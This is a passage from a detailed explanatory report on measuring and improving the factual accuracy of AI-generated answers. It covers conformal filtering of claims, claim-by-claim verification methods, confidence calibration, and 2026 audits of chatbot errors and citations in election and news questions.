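| Books | 86.1% | 81.0% |
| Inventions | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Cities | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| Films | 87.7% | 80.0% |

For the last column, they trained a small network to use a question's wording to predict the threshold it would need. They divided each claim's score by this prediction, then found a single conformal threshold for the adjusted scores. The overall guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, because they trained the network on one group of answers and set the threshold on another. The adjustment largely removed the differences between topics without using the question's topic as an input, although its results varied more between random splits of the data.

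This improves the averages for groups of questions, but questions within a group can still differ greatly in difficulty. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee the error rate exactly for each question from a finite number of examples without strong assumptions. Intuitively, a new question has no past results, so any estimate of its error rate has to rely on results from other questions.

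### Meeting the target by deleting claims

The guarantee held, but both versions of the method deleted about 81% of the true claims in Gemma's texts and 82% of those in texts by a smaller model, Mistral 7B. GPT-4's biographies lost much less correct information, perhaps because Rubashevskii and colleagues used smaller models and scored claims by token probabilities, which separated true from false claims only weakly.

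A system can even meet the target by returning empty answers, because these contain no false claims. Suppose it deletes all the claims in 50 of 100 answers, and 40 of the other 50 are free of errors. By the usual count, 90% of the answers are free of errors, but the figure is only 80% among those that still contain claims.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (March 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues proposed reporting two more figures: the share of answers that are not empty and the share of those that have no errors. They also measured whether a filtered answer still had enough correct information to answer the question. They found that, for answers written with a reference text, the method often left little useful content at strict error limits.

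Better scores reduce this loss, but a larger model does not necessarily produce them. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models matched or outperformed language models that needed over 100 times as much computation. The Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the one with 32 billion.

### New questions that differ from the old ones

The proof assumes exchangeability, which may not hold when the model changes. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using 50 GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then applied those thresholds to answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers fell below the target in several tests, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest for mathematics. Filtering with some entailment scores still met the target, but only by deleting far more true claims, and these scores were less dependable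 with other models.

In another experiment, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. They used only false claims that a language model identified as ones it might have written. The share of error-free answers fell sharply, to well below the target, as the number of false claims rose.

Preparing for such errors helped only when enough of them were added to the past answers. With 25% false replacements in the test answers, adding 10% to the past answers left the results far below the target. Adding 25% or more brought the results back up to the target, but made the threshold so strict that many more answers were empty. A developer would also have to know in advance how common the new errors would be.

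A company that uses conformal prediction therefore needs to label new answers whenever it changes the model, the documents or the way it splits answers into claims. It should also keep checking a random sample of answers, since users can start asking different questions without notice.

### Selecting passages

Conformal prediction can also filter passages before the model reads them. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (May 2026), Geissler, Carella and colleagues set a threshold on the search engine's scores so that about 90% of the correct passages would pass. They counted a passage as correct if it came from the document that held the reference answer and, for one data set, also resembled that answer closely enough.

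This guarantee covers the share of correct passages that a threshold keeps, which can be high even when most of the passages it keeps are incorrect. If 10 of 100 passages are correct, a threshold might keep 9 of them along with 30 of the 90 incorrect ones. It has then kept 90% of the correct passages, but only 23% of the passages it kept (9 of 39) are correct. Geissler and colleagues sometimes describe the guarantee as the chance that a passage above the threshold is correct, but they set the threshold using only the scores of correct passages, so it can't guarantee that.

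They tested the filter on 13 data sets, using the ten highest-ranked passages for each question. If the method worked as intended, about 90% of questions should have had at least one passage above the threshold. Most data sets came close, but two sets of financial questions, TAT-QA and FinQA, reached only 61% and 76%. The search engine often failed to place the correct passage in the top ten, and the threshold did not account for these failures because it was based only on correct passages that the search had found.

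Filtering also made the answers worse where the search was poor. The table shows how often a language model judged Llama 3's answers to be consistent.

| Data set | Questions with a passage above the threshold | Consistent answers, unfiltered | Consistent answers, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| CUAD (contracts) | 94.8% | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
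| E-Manual (product manuals) | 82.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| FinQA | 75.8% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| TAT-QA | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |

A developer can measure the share in the first column of figures before using the filter. On the three data sets where that share was well below 90%, filtering lowered the share of consistent answers by 9 to 16 points, so a low value is a good reason to improve the search before filtering its results.

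## How is a long machine-written answer checked claim by claim?

Conformal filtering can delete false claims from a long answer only after a program has split the answer into claims. Mistakes in the splitting carry over into every later step. Suppose a language model writes this paragraph:

"Jacques Offenbach's father came from the city of Offenbach. He grew up in Cologne. He moved to Paris at 14, after Napoleon III had given him French citizenship. His melodies sparkle like champagne."

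Only the word "after" is false, because Offenbach became a French citizen decades after he moved. A checking program has six steps, and a mistake at any of them can change the result.

1. **Split.** The paragraph makes six claims: the father's origin, the childhood in Cologne, the move at 14, the citizenship, the order of the move and the citizenship, and the sparkling melodies. A program that cuts the third sentence at the comma gets two true claims and loses "after", so the false claim never reaches the checker.
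2. **Rewrite.** Each claim has to make sense alone, because nobody can search for "He grew up in Cologne". If the program takes "he" to mean the father, it turns a true claim into a false one.
3. **Drop what nobody can check.** No source can confirm that melodies sparkle. If this claim stays in, it will count as unsupported.
4. **Find evidence.** The father's origin is true, but the search may return only pages about the son's operettas.
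5. **Judge.** A grounding checker compares each claim with the evidence, and makes the kinds of errors described earlier.
6. **Combine.** The usual score is the share of claims with support.

If the checking is done without mistakes, four of the five checkable claims have support, so the score is 80%. Dropping the word "after" raises it to 100%. Keeping the claim about the melodies lowers it to 67%, and either misreading "he" or missing the evidence about the father lowers it to 60%.

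Some recent systems change the order of the steps. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model select the checkable content, make it self-contained, and identify the relations between its parts before splitting it. This should make the model less likely to lose a word like "after". The model can also stop if it cannot make a sentence self-contained.

### From FActScore to VeriFact

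In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) scored an answer by the percentage of its "atomic facts" that a chosen source supports. An atomic fact is a short statement containing one piece of information. Much later work builds on this score. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each, and Wikipedia supported 58.3% of them. Around 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on each sentence would not have shown which parts were supported. The score relies on the assumptions that whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions suit biographies better than most other texts.

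SAFE, a method from 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. It also added steps to rewrite vague references and remove irrelevant claims. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split one statement about a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Splitting like this gives a model extra points for claims that carry almost no information. The relevance step also deleted some claims that deserved checking.

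VeriScore extracts only claims about events or states that a source could confirm, using the neighbouring sentences as context. Annotators preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 judgements. In a separate test, people compared 320 claims with search results and found support for 55%. The results contradicted fewer than 3% and left the rest undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported, so a low score may result from a poor search rather than a false answer. For example, it marked as unsupported a claim that Japanese people had seen stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because no search result mentioned the tigers and the era together.

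Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, judged 12.7% of 451 claims extracted by SAFE to be incomplete. About half of these had lost a condition. For example, an answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, and SAFE left out the condition about demand. VeriFact uses three language models to find incomplete claims and missing relations, then repairs them. When people repaired incomplete claims by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of the claims. Far fewer were supported afterwards and more were contradicted, so missing context tends to make answers look better than they are.

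### How finely to split

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a program shortens this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", the checker may compare it with a figure for another year or territory. If the program keeps the sentence whole, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail. TriQua keeps the year and the exclusion attached to the population figure but scores the three parts separately, so a wrong year loses one point out of three.

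On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores correlated at about 0.9 with human annotators' scores and differed from them by about 8 percentage points on average. VeriScore's differed by about 9 points, so the choice of unit made little difference here. On short claims that came with their evidence, a model that checked each claim whole did better than any splitting method. Splitting creates more opportunities for error, and one wrongly rejected part is enough to reject the whole claim. TriQua has the advantage of showing which part is wrong.

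Some claims also lose part of their meaning when they are split. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A source may confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence only when it seems complicated. The program maps which people, places and things the sentence connects. If these form one compact network, the program checks the sentence whole. If the network has separate parts or a long chain of connections, the program checks each connection, turns any that remain uncertain into new claims, and searches again.

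The second search makes the checker much better at recognising unsupported sentences. In a version that did not sort sentences by complexity, GPT-4o mini recognised 16% of them after one search and 52% after searching again for the uncertain parts. Doubling the number of search results instead lowered the figure to 11%.

The next table compares ElementCheck with earlier methods, including two designed for speed. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor to VeriScore, and FastFact relies heavily on the checking model's memory. The costs are averages per answer, for answers of about 465 words. Coverage is the share of sentences that received a verdict, and balanced accuracy is calculated only on those sentences. Both are averages over three test sets.

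| Method | Model calls | Searches or page fetches | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 125 | 94 | 96% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 45 | 34 | 74% | 64.5% |
| VeriFastScore | 57 | 20 | 88% | 58.4% |
| FastFact | 23 | 5 | 44% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 26 | 21 | 81% | 64.8% |

Every method except VeriFastScore used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. With a larger model, Qwen3-235B, ElementCheck reached 70.4% and covered 94% of sentences. On sentences that both methods covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore distinguished supported from unsupported almost equally well, so ElementCheck's main advantages are its wider coverage and lower cost. Human checking was far more expensive, at about $4 per biography in 2023. The original VeriScore, which used commercial models, cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each.

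### Accurate but incomplete answers

A model can raise its share of true claims by saying less. The one-sentence biography "Jacques Offenbach was a composer" would score 100%. Min and colleagues give a subtler example, a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded from it.

SAFE and VeriScore respond by setting a number K of true claims that a good answer should contain:

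precision = supported claims / all claims

recall = supported claims / K, but at most 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose K is 20. An answer with four claims, all true, has a recall of 0.2 and a score of 0.33. An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them true, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, and scores 0.89. But an answer with 20 true but trivial claims would score a perfect 1. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims per answer across all the tested models, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Either way, a concise model can lose points because the other models write more.

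A list of facts that the answer should contain tests completeness better. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built such lists for 1,096 questions, partly from popular Reddit answers and partly from the correct claims of four language models. One question was why English was not the official language of the United States. One model's answer correctly stated that the country had no official language at the time, but gave no reason. Its precision was 100% and its recall was 34%.

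The result depends heavily on where the list of facts comes from. GPT-4o covered 77% of the facts in the lists from language models, which included facts from its own answers, but only 17% of the facts in the lists from Reddit.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) gives more weight to facts that are relevant and important. But *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that a fixed list of facts suits some questions poorly. If someone asks for traditional dishes that use an ingredient, two good answers may name entirely different dishes. A history of an invention can include the right events and still be wrong if it puts them in the wrong order.

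Checking whether an answer is complete reverses the usual roles, with each fact the answer should contain treated as the claim and the answer as the supporting text. *FaaF* (Katranidis and Barany, 2024) found that models checking one fact at a time often failed to notice when that fact was missing from an incomplete answer. Putting all the facts into one structured request, with a fixed set of replies, reduced these errors and needed less than a fifth as many calls.

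### What a flagged claim means

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a checker flags 90% of the false claims and passes 90% of the true ones. It flags 45 false claims, but also 95 of the 950 true ones, so only 32% of the 140 flagged claims are false. Of the 860 claims it passes, 5 are false.

The same checker gives very different results for writers of different quality:

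| False claims per 1,000 | Claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are false | Claims passed | Share of passed claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 8% | 892 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 140 | 32% | 860 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 500 | 90% | 500 | 10% |

For an accurate model, most flags are false alarms, so deleting every flagged claim would remove more true claims than false ones. The flags are still useful for deciding what to review, because the 140 flagged claims include 45 of the 50 false ones. For a poor model, a flag is nearly always right, but one in ten of the claims that pass is false. So we need to know how often the model is wrong before we can turn a checker's verdict into a probability that a claim is true.

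Real checkers are less accurate than this. With GPT-5.1, ElementCheck recognised 80% of unsupported sentences and accepted 67% of supported ones. If these rates applied to the 1,000 claims with 50 false ones, it would flag about 353, and only 11% of those would be false.

The overall score is also misleading. If a share p of the claims is true, the checker with 90% accuracy on both kinds passes

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

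A model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, while one that is right half the time scores exactly 50%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. Someone who knows the checker's error rates can work backward from the score to estimate how often the model is right, but this does not show which verdicts are wrong.

An automatic scorer's errors can cancel out, as they did for one of the scorers Min and colleagues tested. That version, based on the open model LLaMA, estimated that 58.7% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies were supported, almost the same as the human figure of 58.3%. Another version, which used ChatGPT and retrieved text, judged individual facts better but accepted too many unsupported ones, so its estimate was 65.1%. A scorer whose errors cancel out for a writer that is 58% accurate may be far off for one that is 95% accurate, so developers need to retest it as models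 improve.

### Expressing confidence in a long answer

Suppose an answer makes 30 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are true is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Rating the whole answer at 21% would be correct but unhelpful, because we should expect 28 or 29 of the claims to be true.

*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead spreads the confidence over degrees of correctness, as in "I am x% confident that this answer is y% correct". The model either grades its own answer several times or compares it with other answers it has generated. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the answer is 0.8 correct and a 30% chance that it is 0.4 correct, and the true grade is 0.6. Both values are 0.2 away from the true grade, so Wasserstein similarity, one of the paper's three measures, is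 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The other two measures test whether confidence rises with correctness and whether it helps select good answers.

They intended to treat the true grade as a distribution too, since graders can disagree. But their grader, GPT-4, was so consistent that they used just one grade per answer. Readers still can't tell from such a distribution which claims to doubt.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) include a model's confidence in the text it writes, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They call a model linguistically calibrated if readers of its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

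To train Llama 2 7B for this, they first sampled many paragraphs on each topic. Another model summarised these, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Llama learned to imitate the summaries. Llama then wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used each one to forecast the answer to a question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. A probability of 60% earns −0.5 and one of 5% earns −3.0, so a paragraph that misleads the reader gets a much lower reward.

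Human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's text than from the text of a version trained only for accuracy, and their forecasts were at least about as accurate. The researchers had told both kinds of reader to ignore what they already knew. The improvement in calibration also carried over to biographies, where Band and colleagues checked it claim by claim.

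An expression of uncertainty can still leave out the correct answer. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model wrote that it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa. The model also made more vague claims, which are easier to get right, and Band and colleagues think this partly explains its higher accuracy on biographies.

Readers can also interpret the same phrase differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a phrase such as "probably" by a range of probabilities readers might take it to mean. The system estimates the confidence in an answer and corrects it by Platt scaling. It then looks up phrases that convey the corrected level and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. If the correction lowers 90% to 65%, "certainly" might become "probably".

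This reduced calibration error by up to 58% when the test questions came from the same data set as the questions used to fit the correction. But the readers were three small language models, and the test questions had short answers. In a long answer, each claim would need its own estimate and phrase, and a paragraph full of hedges could be hard to read.

### When the writer and the checker share a model or a source

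A checker that uses the same model as the writer may have learned the same mistakes. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own biographies from memory, it accepted 90.1% of the facts, compared with 58.3% for human annotators using Wikipedia. It also accepted 82.1% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies, where people accepted 42.5%, so the results don't show that it favoured its own work. It may have shared InstructGPT's mistakes, or it may have accepted anything plausible. When it was given passages from Wikipedia, its estimate for its own biographies fell to 65.1%.

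Shared mistakes also make a checker's test results unreliable. Suppose the checker makes the same mistake as the writer on 20 of the 50 false claims in the earlier example. It passes all 20 and flags 90% of the other 30, so it catches 27 of the 50, or 54%. A test on another model's errors might still show that it catches 90%.

Checking an answer with a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes, but models learn from much of the same text and so may share mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other far more than with human annotators about whether a source supported a claim. Methods that save searches by relying on the checker's memory, such as FastFact, are more exposed to shared mistakes than methods that look up every claim.

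Looking up every claim doesn't help if the writer and the checker find the same unreliable page. A checker that found Thomas Germain's blog post would pass the false claim that he had won a hot-dog-eating championship. Even if it ignored the pages cited in the answer and looked for others, a news site that had copied the story would mislead it just as easily. If a claim has only one original source, a careful checker would report that nobody has confirmed it independently.

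## What do audits of AI answers and their citations find?

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the project's first report, covers 22 questions on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the repeated answers by hand on five criteria: accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on democratic questions.

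The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claim behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old figures as current or missed a change of policy. Several gave one set of rules for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. In a few cases the answers were inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently. Auditors who ask each question only once can easily miss this kind of error.

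Chatbots did worse on false claims that were just starting to spread. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked them about fake content circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Several models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its fact checks.

Two days later, a similar test gave a much better result. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, and the chatbots did surprisingly well. The stories were one to eight months old, and NewsGuard had already documented them, so a search could probably find corrections. But the availability of corrections doesn't explain why chatbots repeated some claims after Full Fact had corrected them. One charity's article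 may be hard to find among many copies of the false story.

### Figures for current models

Google DeepMind released a test of consistency called Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. It uses easy questions, such as school arithmetic and simple logic puzzles, and asks each one many times. A model earns credit for a question only if it is right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. When one correct answer in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%.

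The best model therefore makes at least one mistake on about one easy question in 13 when asked repeatedly, but its error rate on a single attempt must be lower. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer a question correctly ten times out of ten only about 90% of the time. Comparing repeated answers could catch many of these errors, since the model usually gets the same question right. However, the exam doesn't reward abstention, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit, the same as one that guesses wrong.

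Asking the same question in different words exposes more errors than repeating it exactly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four older models, comparing five answers to one wording of a question with one answer to each of five wordings. Changing the wording lowered the share of questions that the models answered correctly all five times by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. People rarely phrase a question exactly as a test does, so a score from one wording will overstate how reliable a model is for them.

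For ordinary factual answers, many of the available figures come from the companies that make the models. According to Aigazine, OpenAI reported in December 2025 that 0.8% of the claims made by GPT-5.2 Thinking were wrong and that 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the answers. The two figures are compatible because a response makes several claims. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 5.5% in a response with seven claims and 21% in a response with 30.

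OpenAI's later results are harder to interpret. Van Weelie (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* that when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it found responses with a factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.2% or from 3% to 1%. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases flagged by users. These cases can show whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but they are presumably much harder than average, so they can't show how often it is wrong in ordinary use.

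Models also score far lower on some subjects than on others. *MSQA* (2026) tests factual knowledge about different cultures in several languages. Eight models averaged 54.7 on its easy and medium questions and 38.9 on its hard ones. Even the easy questions concern knowledge that is common only within a culture. The most common error was misidentifying a cultural symbol, often by naming one that is better known internationally.

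### Audits before the 2026 American elections

The midterm elections in November 2026 prompted several large audits. Dewey Digital, a firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. It asked about 63 close races, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 5.1% of answers in an October sample contained a clear factual error. Of the answers to practical questions about voting, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

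These averages combine services with very different error rates. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven services answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting.

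Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* had already reported higher error rates in May. The company's experts judged more than 12,500 answers about news and current events from four chatbots. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. The share was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude also had the highest average score for source quality, so good sources did not prevent errors.

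Voting rules are easy to get wrong because they vary by state and often by county, and can change between elections. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, assessed whether six models' answers about these rules were clear, complete and up to date. It also examined how the models handled unverified claims from users, which kinds of sources they cited, and whether their answers were worse in Spanish.

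An answer can also leave out something a voter needs without saying anything false. The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works with state officials, collected nearly a thousand answers from ChatGPT's free version and Google's AI search in six swing states. *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that the two services connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time and often gave incomplete answers. A list of candidates with one name missing would pass a claim-by-claim check, because every name on it is correct.

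### Earlier audits of citations

The first large audit of citations in AI search dates from 2023. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four services: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators applied the "according to" test to each sentence and its citations, and the researchers calculated two scores:

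citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / sentences that need support

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites two pages that each support half of it, the second cites a page that doesn't support it, and the third cites nothing. Only the first sentence has full support, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations help support their sentence, so precision is 67%. A service could get high recall by citing every page it found for every sentence, but its precision would be low.

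Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. One answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, but the NASA page it cited said only that the telescope had confirmed a planet's existence for the first time.

A high score on either measure does not show that an answer is useful or true. The services whose answers seemed most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96, presumably across just four services. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying closely from a page makes a citation accurate but can fill the answer with irrelevant material. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI similarly warned that answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors.

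Citations have probably improved since 2023. Oumi's more recent figure for Google's AI Overviews is lower, at 39%, but it is for whole overviews rather than sentences. If every overview made three claims and support for each were independent, about 73% of claims would need support for 39% of overviews to have all three supported.

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked eight tools with live search, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Grok, for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because the researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results.

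Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools generally gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined to answer. The tools invented some links, and other links led to copies of the original articles on different sites. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Licensing deals between AI companies and publishers did not guarantee accurate citations.

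In a broader test later that year, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They checked each answer's accuracy and sources, whether it gave enough context, and whether it kept opinion separate from fact. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concludes that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news in every language and country. The assistants have changed since then, but in 2026 Full Fact still found answers with missing context.

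### Which errors a support check can catch

These audits describe several kinds of error, and a different signal is needed to detect each.

| Error | Signal that could catch it | Would a support check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | The page does not exist | Yes, if the checker has to open the page |
| Real reference that does not support the claim | The claim and the page do not match | Usually |
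| Faithful report of a false source | Source reliability, or independent sources that disagree | No |
| Outdated source | The page's date, or a newer version | No, unless the claim says when it applies |
| Omitted qualification | A fuller or more specific source | Only if the cited text contains the qualification |

Invented references are the easiest to detect, because a program can try to open each link. But a page that fails to open may have moved, or its publisher may block automated visitors. If a link leads to a copy of an article, as in the Tow Center's test, a support check will accept it because the copy supports the claim as well as the original does. A reader might then wrongly count the copy as a second source.

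When a source is false, as with Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship, a better support checker makes no difference.

Outdated information is hard to detect for the same reason. Suppose a government page from last year gives a benefit rate of £80 a week, and the rate is now £85. An answer that says "the rate is £80" agrees with the page but is out of date. If the answer says "the rate in 2026 is £80", a careful checker could notice that the page refers to 2025. A program could also rate pages lower as they age, but a birth date on a ten-year-old page is still correct, while a voting deadline can change within weeks.

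Checking an answer against its cited page should catch some omitted qualifications but would probably miss others. The consumer organisation Which? found that Copilot wrongly told users they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. If the cited page lists the exceptions, a strict checker should reject the claim. But a page written for people in England may say that most adults pay for prescriptions without mentioning that prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An answer that applies this page to the whole UK would probably pass.

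Sometimes the error is in the question. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin reports that researchers at Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest an annual Isa allowance of £25,000, when the limit on these tax-free British savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure. Every sentence of such advice could have support, so a checker would also need to extract claims from the question to catch the error.

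The signals a service needs therefore depend on the errors it makes. Many of the problems in Full Fact's benchmark, such as old figures and rules for the wrong part of the country, could easily pass a support check. But in Forum AI's test, Claude made frequent errors despite using good sources, which suggests that some of its answers misread their sources or added claims from memory. A support check can catch both kinds of error.

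### Why the headline figures cannot be compared

An error rate can vary by a factor of almost 40 depending on what an audit asks and counts:

| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Like real ChatGPT conversations | A wrong claim | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | The same | A response with a major error | 5.8% |
| IFPG | All election questions | An answer with a clear factual error | 5.1% |
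| IFPG | The same | A clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% |
| IFPG | How to vote | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |
| Humanity's First Exam, best model | Easy questions | Not right every time | 7.6% |
| Forum AI | News and current events | An answer with any factual error | About 30% |

Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports still higher error rates, of up to 48%, in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. A guide to a whole ballot contains many facts, any of which could be wrong. The average error rate could also be much lower than the 48% maximum.

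Audits also differ in what they count as an error. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic", which is a judgement of how serious the faults were. In its test of money advice, Which? gave up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility, so an answer with no points for accuracy could still score 80 out of 100.

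Refusals can lower an error rate without making the answers better. In IFPG's audit, 32% of replies to Spanish questions about voting were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Suppose a service gets 100 questions, fails to answer 32 and gives 10 wrong answers. It got 10% of all questions wrong, but about 15% of those it answered. Among the four services Liu and colleagues tested, NeevaAI declined nearly 23% of queries and the others almost none. They did not find that declining more often led to better scores.

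A chatbot's name is not enough to identify what an audit tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), free and paying users of ChatGPT had different default models after the August 2026 update, and paying users could also choose how much effort the model put into a response. Developers often use a programming interface instead, which may lack the consumer product's safeguards. Before three German state elections in 2024, AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated systems, found that 45% to 60% of the answers Gemini gave through this interface were inaccurate. In the browser, Gemini blocked election questions very effectively, so most voters would never have seen those answers.

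Comparisons within one audit avoid many of these problems. IFPG and Forum AI used different questions, but each found that Claude's error rate was at least three times ChatGPT's, which is better evidence of a real difference than either percentage alone. Repeating the same test also shows whether models are improving. In OpenAI's test, the share of responses with a major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

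## Do citations and confidence ratings help readers?

People learn much of what they know from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) gives the example of a student who says they are from Vermont. The teacher believes it without checking, assuming that the student knows where they come from and is being sincere. Magnus argues that a chatbot's answer lacks this backing, because a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense and so cannot be sincere or insincere.

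If the teacher had doubts, there could be other reasons to believe the student. The student may have been truthful in the past, may have nothing to gain from lying, would be embarrassed if caught, and can answer further questions. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs such reasons. David Hume held that we should believe testimony only as far as experience shows that such reports tend to be true. Thomas Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe each other, so we may accept what we hear unless we have a reason to doubt it. The disagreement may matter less for chatbots than for people, because Hume would ask for a record of accuracy, and Reid's default relies on a human inclination to truthfulness that a machine may not have.

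### Choosing whom to believe

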